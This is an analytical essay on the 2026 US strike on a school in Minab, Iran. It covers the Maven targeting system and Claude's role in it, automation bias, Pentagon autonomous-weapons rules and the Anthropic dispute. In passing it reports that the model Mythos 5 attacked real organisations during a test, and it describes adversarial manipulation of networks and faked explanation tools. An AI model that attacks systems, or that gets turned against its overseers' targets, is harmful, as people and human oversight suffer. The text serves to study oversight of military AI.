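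In a preliminary finding in March, US military investigators had traced the strike to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reports their finding that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used this data to set the coordinates while attacking the base. The investigators called this a targeting mistake, but the UN mission judged it to be recklessness by people who knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

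A Reuters report, carried in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), adds that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Relying on that intelligence is a different kind of error from relying on an old database entry, though both may have contributed to the strike.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published its inquiry into the strike. Egypt Independent reports that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed more examination. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers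 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) appeared.

Counts of the dead vary.

| Dead | Children among them | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 120 | Minab's prosecutor | Shalev |
| 157 | 123 | Independent investigators | Shalev |
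| At least 156 | Most | UN mission | YAC News |
| 157 | Not stated | UN mission | EconoTimes |
| 168 | Most | Iranian state media | NPR |
| 182 | 168 | Iranian state media | Egypt Independent |

The figure in the last row may come from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children. Early counts in the American press were also higher. Defense One (2026) reported 175 dead in March. Iranian figures weren't always consistent either. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes an announcement of at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but the 66 boys and 54 girls it lists add up to 120. A total of 156 or 157 is probably closest. The research group Airwars has published the names and ages of the dead it could document (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026).

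### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. Google withdrew after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over, as Democracy Now! recounts. The project produced algorithms that recognise objects in images, and later a single display, the Maven Smart System, that brings many kinds of intelligence together. Public accounts suggest roughly this sequence:

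1. **Collecting.** The system takes in drone video, satellite images, radar data and text.
2. **Detecting.** Neural networks trained on such images mark vehicles, people and other objects. The military calls this computer vision.
3. **Combining.** The system shows the detections together with intelligence records of known sites. Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.
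4. **Proposing.** The system helps to pick out the most important targets and the weapons to use against them.
5. **Approving.** Officers review the proposals, and a commander decides whether to strike.
6. **Assessing.** AI tools help to judge the damage afterwards.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the first two steps, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the fourth. The account of Claude's part comes from The New York Times (2026). The second step certainly uses deep learning, as does any step that involves Claude. It's less clear how much the ranking and the choice of weapons depend on learned models, since ordinary software can do both. People carry out the fifth step, but in the same program, where they can plan a strike by clicking and dragging.

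A target doesn't have to pass through every step. Computer vision may detect a missile launcher on a lorry, but a building that has been in a database for years can enter at the third step without any neural network having processed an image of it. If the preliminary inquiry is right about the old data, the Minab school probably entered this way.

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy may therefore have little bearing on the case. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as poor weather. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites these figures to support Ukrainian drone makers' distrust of automatic targeting. They are a good reason to distrust detections of camouflaged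 vehicles. But a network that identified every building perfectly could still have reported only "building" at Minab, and the system would have relied on the database for who was using it.

### Whether Maven proposed the school

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

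Other accounts cast doubt on the AI's role. People who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the strike to human error. In March, The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault, and that Claude does not directly create targets. Lawyers at the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, cited the newspaper's reporting in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* when they cautioned that the strike had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-powered tools.

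These reports conflict less than they seem to. "Recommended" could mean that a model weighed evidence and ranked the school highly, or only that Maven displayed a site that a database already listed as military. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently, which is consistent with either meaning. The Pentagon presumably has records of what Maven displayed, to whom and for how long, and these would settle much of the question.

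Several people with relevant experience insist that a human made the decision. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Cooper said in March that AI had cut the time for some work from hours or days to seconds, but that people always decide what to strike and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final call. That was his opinion, and the unpublished inquiry may contain better evidence, but they are probably right. If so, the process included human approval and the approval failed, so it is important to know what the approver could see.

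### Old records

Bloomberg found that the military's databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility when it was a working school, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the people who needed the note didn't read it, partly because the military's computer systems weren't connected, according to The Decoder, which cites a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry.

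There were other chances to find the error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources showed a school. Specialists can compare old and new images in detail, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked them to. Without such a comparison, reviewers working from the old record had little reason to doubt it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN about repeated warnings to re-check outdated intelligence, which senior officials ignored. The record may have been so old partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

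A better view into the model would hardly have helped here, because the mistake was in the input. If a trusted database lists a site as an "IRGC facility" and a model proposes it as a target, the model's activations will show the concept of a military base, as they should given that record. Reviewers needed to see the source of the record and the date someone last confirmed it, which a line on the screen could have shown without any research on neural networks.

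The law already required attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to presume in cases of doubt that a school is civilian. Writers on this strike disagree about how much AI changes the duty to verify. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* argues that forces that use AI to support targeting must also verify that the AI is accurate and reliable. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to treating AI as a separate source of error, and argues that lawyers should examine the people, data and software together. The second view fits Minab better, because certifying that Maven worked perfectly would not have shown how old the agency's records were.

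### Fewer people and less time

In 2025, the Pentagon moved to close the office and training centre it had set up to reduce civilian harm. Staff there helped commands understand where civilians lived and worked near possible targets. Critics of the cuts connect them with Minab, and an experienced specialist might well have asked for a recent image. But nobody has shown publicly that the cuts removed a reviewer who would have examined this target. Access to the model's internals couldn't have replaced such a specialist, who would mainly have contributed knowledge from outside the system.

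The pace of the campaign is better documented. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Suppose Maven proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers each work ten hours:

20 × 10 × 60 = 12,000 minutes, and 12,000 / 1,000 = 12 minutes per target

If two people must check every target independently, each has six minutes. If a proper check of recent imagery takes an hour, the same staff can check 200 targets a day, and checking all 1,000 would take 100 reviewers. The existing staff could instead spend two hours on each of the 50 most doubtful targets and about six minutes on each of the others. But this depends on knowing which targets are doubtful, and the school's record looked ordinary.

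These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the military knows how long reviewers spent on the school. The example probably overstates the importance of speed at Minab. The strike came on the first day of a planned campaign, the building could not move, and its record had been wrong for years, so somebody could have checked the record weeks earlier. Speed better explains errors later in a war, when targets appear and disappear within hours.

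Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that these systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If so, making the model easier to understand could make the problem worse, because a short, clear explanation might let each reviewer approve targets faster, and a commander might then ask for more targets instead of more careful checks.

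### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It is a plausible explanation for the Minab strike, but no public evidence shows what the approving officers thought. They may have trusted the database rather than Maven. Experiments can show only how common the tendency is, not whether it affected this decision.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

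Medical studies provide evidence from more realistic work. *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), pooled studies of software that advises clinicians. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, so if clinicians got 20% of cases wrong on their own, they would get about 25% wrong when given wrong advice. This effect is much smaller than in the student experiment, perhaps because clinicians could weigh the advice against their own knowledge.

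*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a national security experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an initial answer, some participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

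So a short course on AI might make officers trust it more than they should, if knowledge causes the difference. The experiment doesn't show that it does, because people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public identifying pictures in a survey, with no lives at stake. Trained targeting officers would probably do better on the pictures, but they work under time pressure and orders, which the survey didn't include.

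Only weak evidence supports explanations as a remedy. They helped people reject an AI's bad help in one of DARPA's user studies, but the students in the flying task often failed to use the accurate gauges they already had.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The same weakness appeared in war long before deep learning. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Britain's inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

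Patriot used rules that people had written, so it wasn't opaque in the way a neural network is. British investigators could trace the accident partly to the criteria for recognising such missiles, which were very broad because they had to cover threats from all over the world. Readable software made the accident easier to explain, but it didn't help a crew who had one minute to decide while their screen showed an incoming missile.

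The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in a 2005 review of Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units during the war. This gave the system millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Even one error in a million would have produced several false alarms, and catching each one depended on a crew's willingness to doubt the system. Maven also handles very large numbers of cases, so even a low error rate may regularly produce wrong proposals.

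### Maven's early use in Somalia

US forces introduced Maven's computer-vision tools at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, after training them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi, writing for Airwars in November 2026, reports that civilian harm increased afterwards and finds no evidence that the tools reduced it.

The increase in civilian harm counts against the claim that such tools make strikes more careful, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The military has kept secret how many strikes used the algorithms, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in early 2017, and strikes became more frequent, so civilian harm would probably have risen even without Maven.

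A strike in Syria shows more clearly how a correct detection can contribute to a wrong decision. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that the men were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected this claim and did not release the results of a second review.

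If Barakat's account is true, the network correctly detected a vehicle on the road. A saliency map would have highlighted the vehicle and looked convincing. But the commander needed to know who was inside, which the network could not determine.

### More AI to check the intelligence

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a proposed target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The Yeshiva World reported these changes, citing Bloomberg.

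The case for this remedy is fairly strong because it addresses the failure investigators found. A program can compare old and recent images of every target and search every analyst's notes, which 20 people can't do in a day. Its errors can also do much less harm than a wrongly proposed target, which can kill a classroom of children. If the program wrongly flags a real military target, somebody loses an hour checking it.

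Suppose that 10 of the same 1,000 targets are civilian. A checker flags 8 of the 10 and mistakenly flags 99 of the 990 military targets. Reviewers spend an hour on each of these 107, which takes 6,420 of their 12,000 minutes and leaves about six minutes for each of the other 893. Two civilian sites remain among those 893, which is much better than ten, provided that reviewers still use the six minutes and don't treat the absence of a flag as clearance. The students in the flying task made that error when their aid gave no alert.

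The benefit also disappears if commanders use the new tool to process targets faster. With 2,000 targets and the same error rates, the checker flags 214. Spending an hour on each would take 12,840 minutes, which is more than the reviewers have, and would leave no time for the unflagged targets.

Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. Unless someone changes a false entry, it will return in the next plan. A checker that relies on the same database may miss the error. Some defence officials and outside experts remain worried for this reason.

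Public information is useful because it comes from outside the military's own files, but anyone can add to it, including an adversary. An enemy could list a missile store online as a clinic to protect it, or spread false reports of soldiers in a real school, hoping that a strike would turn opinion against the attacker. A check that combines public sources with recent imagery is harder to fool than either alone, though not impossible.

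The new checks seem worth adding to human review, but they seem a poor reason to reduce it. Opacity matters more for the checker than it did for the old record, because when the checker raises no flag, a reviewer can't tell whether it compared the images and found nothing or failed to recognise a playground under shadow. Central Command could measure how often the checker misses civilian sites, without interpreting the network, by secretly adding known schools and clinics with outdated military labels to the list of proposed targets. It could then count how many the checker flags and how many of the rest the reviewers catch.

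## The Pentagon's approval rules and what must be shown before use

Central Command improved its checks on Maven after a strike went wrong. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons that choose their own targets, is meant to catch problems beforehand. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In 2026 the White House ordered another revision, and auditors reported deep cuts to the office that oversees weapons tests. The Pentagon also cut off an AI supplier in a dispute partly about autonomous weapons.

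### Which weapons need senior review

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

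Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding (operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

The examples below apply the directive's definitions and exemptions.

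| Weapon or program | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank formation that an operator has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model | Yes | The drone selects the targets |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles | No | Local defence against objects |
| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | No | Neither lethal nor kinetic |
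| Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve | No | A person selects the target |
| Program that breaks into enemy networks by itself | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |

These exemptions depend on what a person decides and what the weapon does, not on how well anyone understands the software. A system like Maven can therefore use very opaque models without senior review, as long as officers select the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Minab strike is a good reason to take that proposal seriously.

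The exemption for cyber capabilities dates from 2012. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern such systems and that the department saw no need to add them to this one. Since then, Mythos 5 has attacked real organisations during a test, which weakens the case for treating autonomous hacking as a separate and lesser problem.

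### What the reviewers have to verify

The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". A commander could exercise that judgment by setting an area and a time limit, then launching a drone that finds its own targets. If the drone can't finish within those limits, it has to stop the attack or ask an operator for further input.

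CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the revised text doesn't use it either. Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who claimed that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop.

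The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A low average failure rate on a test range wouldn't meet this standard. But the directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate, or specify how long a hired opponent must keep trying or whether the opponent gets a copy of the network. These details could decide whether a weapon passes, since the Go program KataGo beat ordinary opponents for years and then lost to one that had trained against it. Reviewers could disagree about whether a month of decoys and jamming is enough, or whether the weapon must face an attacker trained against its own network.

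The Department of Defense also wants relevant staff to be able to inspect, audit and explain the technology and data behind a weapon. If this meant explaining each output, no large neural network could meet the standard today. The department probably means something weaker, since under its ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, staff should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". An engineer who can describe the training data, the test results and the known limits might meet that standard without being able to explain why the network fired at a particular lorry.

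A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Including countermeasures is sensible because a new enemy tactic can invalidate old test results even if the weapon is unchanged. Officials decide whether retraining a network counts as a substantial change. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system to correct unintended behaviour, and later changes require further testing.

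In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the separate requirements for testing and human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces legislative text that would require the defense secretary to give notice of waivers.

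### Fewer testers and a rewrite

Enforcing a demanding test rule takes staff. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that it was back up to 45 by September. Over about the same period, the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. There were 2.1 programmes per post before the cuts and 3.8 with 45 posts, although some of these posts are administrative and the count leaves out military staff.

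*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, says that remaining staff were overseeing programmes they lacked the expertise for. Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare, which matter because jamming and false signals are obvious ways to attack a learned system. The GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. Hegseth has defended the wider push for speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That can be right when troops urgently need a weapon, but it's less persuasive when an enemy can look for the weapon's faults, since faults that testing would have found may be discovered in battle instead.

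The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Under Directive 3000.09, reviewers must check that a weapon is consistent with this plan.

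In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum to accelerate the department's adoption of AI. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It also calls for standard testing methods and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it does not include explainability among those qualities. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, which people can do without knowing why the system produced those results.

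Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week later. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego warned that a foreign adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allies or civilians so that the host country would expel US forces. Ordinary trials would not catch this kind of attack, because the adversary gains from the weapon hitting the wrong target rather than from it missing.

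The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The department doesn't seem to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill with its own provisions on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes them as emphasising human judgement and responsibility while largely endorsing such weapons. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

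### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should decide whether a model is fit for such weapons. Anthropic's contracts let the department use Claude widely but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion. In January, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept that language.

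Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that the Pentagon was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and simulation. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's best AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to help improve that reliability, but the department had not accepted. The company also complained that the latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on either of its two limits (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

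Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said publicly that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, and wanted only to use Claude for all lawful purposes. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could later change the permitted uses of Claude than about how to use it in 2026.

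The department's argument is reasonable because a commander can't plan around a tool that a company might withdraw, and voters can remove a government but not a supplier's board. NSPM-11 later turned this argument into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on.

A contract that allows any lawful use leaves the standard of reliability almost entirely to the department, because Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, which it can waive or rewrite. The supplier usually knows more than the department about how the model fails, but it may still not know enough. Anthropic's own tests, for example, gave little warning of what Mythos 5 would do. Assurances from the supplier or the department can't replace a test that an independent body designs and runs.

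The war with Iran began the day after the deadline, while Claude was in use inside Maven. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic went to court. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its information systems posed a national-security risk. The ruling concerns procurement law and does not settle whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough to select targets. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that the company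 was weighing its options.

### The case for requiring explanations

Anthropic and the department argued about reliability and control. Some lawyers and campaigners also want a rule against using any weapon whose decisions no one can explain.

One reason is accountability. After a wrongful killing, investigators have to find out whether the fault lay in the training data, the network, the sensor or the officer's choice to use the weapon there. If they can't tell, they may blame the wrong person or nobody, and the fault may remain in every other copy of the system.

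Another reason to require explanation is to prevent harm. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard has to respond, they can check the video and see that there is no weapon. If the same network controls an autonomous weapon, the person may be dead before anyone looks. Users could avoid this by not using the weapon in situations where the network makes such errors, but if the network is opaque, they may not know which situations those are. This seems the best argument for explanation, because it concerns what a commander can do before anyone is hurt.

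The law of war provides weaker support. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to control the effects of their weapons. A weapon must behave predictably enough for them to do this, but that doesn't require anyone to know why it acts as it does. An explanation would help show that the weapon is predictable, and a good enough test might too.

Because nobody can yet reliably explain a large network's outputs, a strict requirement would also either ban such networks or encourage suppliers to make up plausible explanations. Slack and colleagues showed that a supplier can easily make a standard explanation tool give an innocent explanation.

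### Handlers instead of users

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks the demand for explanation misunderstands trust. His argument in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) starts from Malle and Ullman's finding that people who say they trust someone can mean that the person is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. Repeated tests can show that an opaque weapon is capable and reliable. If it also holds fire whenever the target is unclear or civilians are near, one might loosely call it ethical. Commanders already trust soldiers in all four ways without seeing into their minds.

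Wood compares relying on opaque AI to working with a trained dog. Armies have long used animals that are well trained and usually dependable but sometimes disobey for reasons nobody can see. Training affects not only whether a dog does a task but how. A hunting retriever told to fetch will run straight for the object, while a guide dog will first make sure that its owner is safe. A good handler gets to know an individual animal, senses when something is wrong, and remains responsible for letting it off the leash. Wood wants people to see themselves as handlers of opaque systems, because "user" suggests a tool that does exactly what it is told.

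Wood and Rebera point out that a person "in the loop" may lack the understanding, speed or independence of mind to intervene. They propose training handlers' character, intuition and practical judgement, which they think no one can reduce to rules. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss the reason a decent officer would hold fire. They also treat judgement as a finite resource, which implies that officers asked to make a thousand decisions a day will make worse ones.

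Both papers are right that responsibility should stay with people and that buying an explanation tool doesn't create a competent team. Wood also accepts that the comparison with animals is imperfect and intends it as a starting point. But the differences are large when an adversary is involved.

The main problem is relying on familiarity. Professional Go players studied with KataGo for years without learning that it misjudged rings of stones. A handler's sense of how a system behaves comes from the situations in which they have worked together, and an enemy will look for different ones. Wood concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not make behaviour predictable, and that owners who know their pets well aren't always the best at predicting what they will do.

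A dog also stays the same dog, whereas engineers sometimes changed the AI pilot overnight during the X-62A flights. After such an update, the handler's experience may be with a system that no longer exists. An enemy also can't copy a dog and practise against it a million times, or use one trick to turn every dog in the army at once, but both are possible with drones that share a network.

Comparing deep-learning systems with soldiers has similar limits. People are opaque too, and they often give false reasons for what they did. But most of their mistakes are of kinds that other people recognise, and a court can question and punish them.

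An approving authority needs some evidence that a handler has intuition. Testers can score intuition that no one can put into words by counting how often the handler takes over from the AI when it is necessary and when it is not, the same count that would test a pilot's trust in an AI. Without such a score, "trained judgement" is as hard to check as the network. Even excellent judgement depends on accurate facts, so a virtuous officer would still mistake a site for a military base if the database wrongly listed it as one.

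So neither camp has a general answer. Requiring an explanation for every output is too demanding, and an explanation from an unreliable tool can't be trusted. The handler approach suits a slow, supervised system that rarely changes and whose operator can see the same scene as the machine, such as a robot that searches a building for bombs. It is much less suited to a swarm beyond radio range.

### The double black box

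All of these arguments assume that someone outside the programme can check what it has shown. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, calls the difficulty of doing so a "double black box". The inner box is the model, which even its makers can't fully understand. The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, which stops legislators, courts and the public from learning what the model does, how officials tested it or whether it has failed.

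The rules in Directive 3000.09 are public, but officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers are strict, whether anyone has used the waiver, or whether programmes avoid the process by labelling their weapons semi-autonomous.

The opacity of deep-learning systems and the secrecy around military programs make each other worse. Outsiders found KataGo's weakness because the program was free to download and anyone could attack it. Far fewer people look for faults in a classified network, and some of them want it to succeed. Publishing a weapon's test failures would show an enemy ways to beat it, which justifies hiding the details from the enemy but not from cleared inspectors or congressional committees.

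A government can lift the secrecy around its AI weapons by order, although that wouldn't make the models themselves easier to understand. It could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, rejected and exempted without revealing how any of them works. If it won't, oversight falls to insiders with clearances, which makes the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office more serious than they would be for an ordinary product. Suppliers are also among the few outsiders who know something about both the models and their secret military uses, and after the Anthropic case they may be more reluctant to object.

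### What governments have agreed

International commitments are much looser than the Pentagon's rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and in November 2026 they decided to start drafting rules. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Both the United States and Russia have resisted a binding text.

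Governments have made stronger statements about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements includes a way to check compliance. They also cover only the decision, not the advice that leads to it, so a president who followed a language model's recommendation to strike would still comply.
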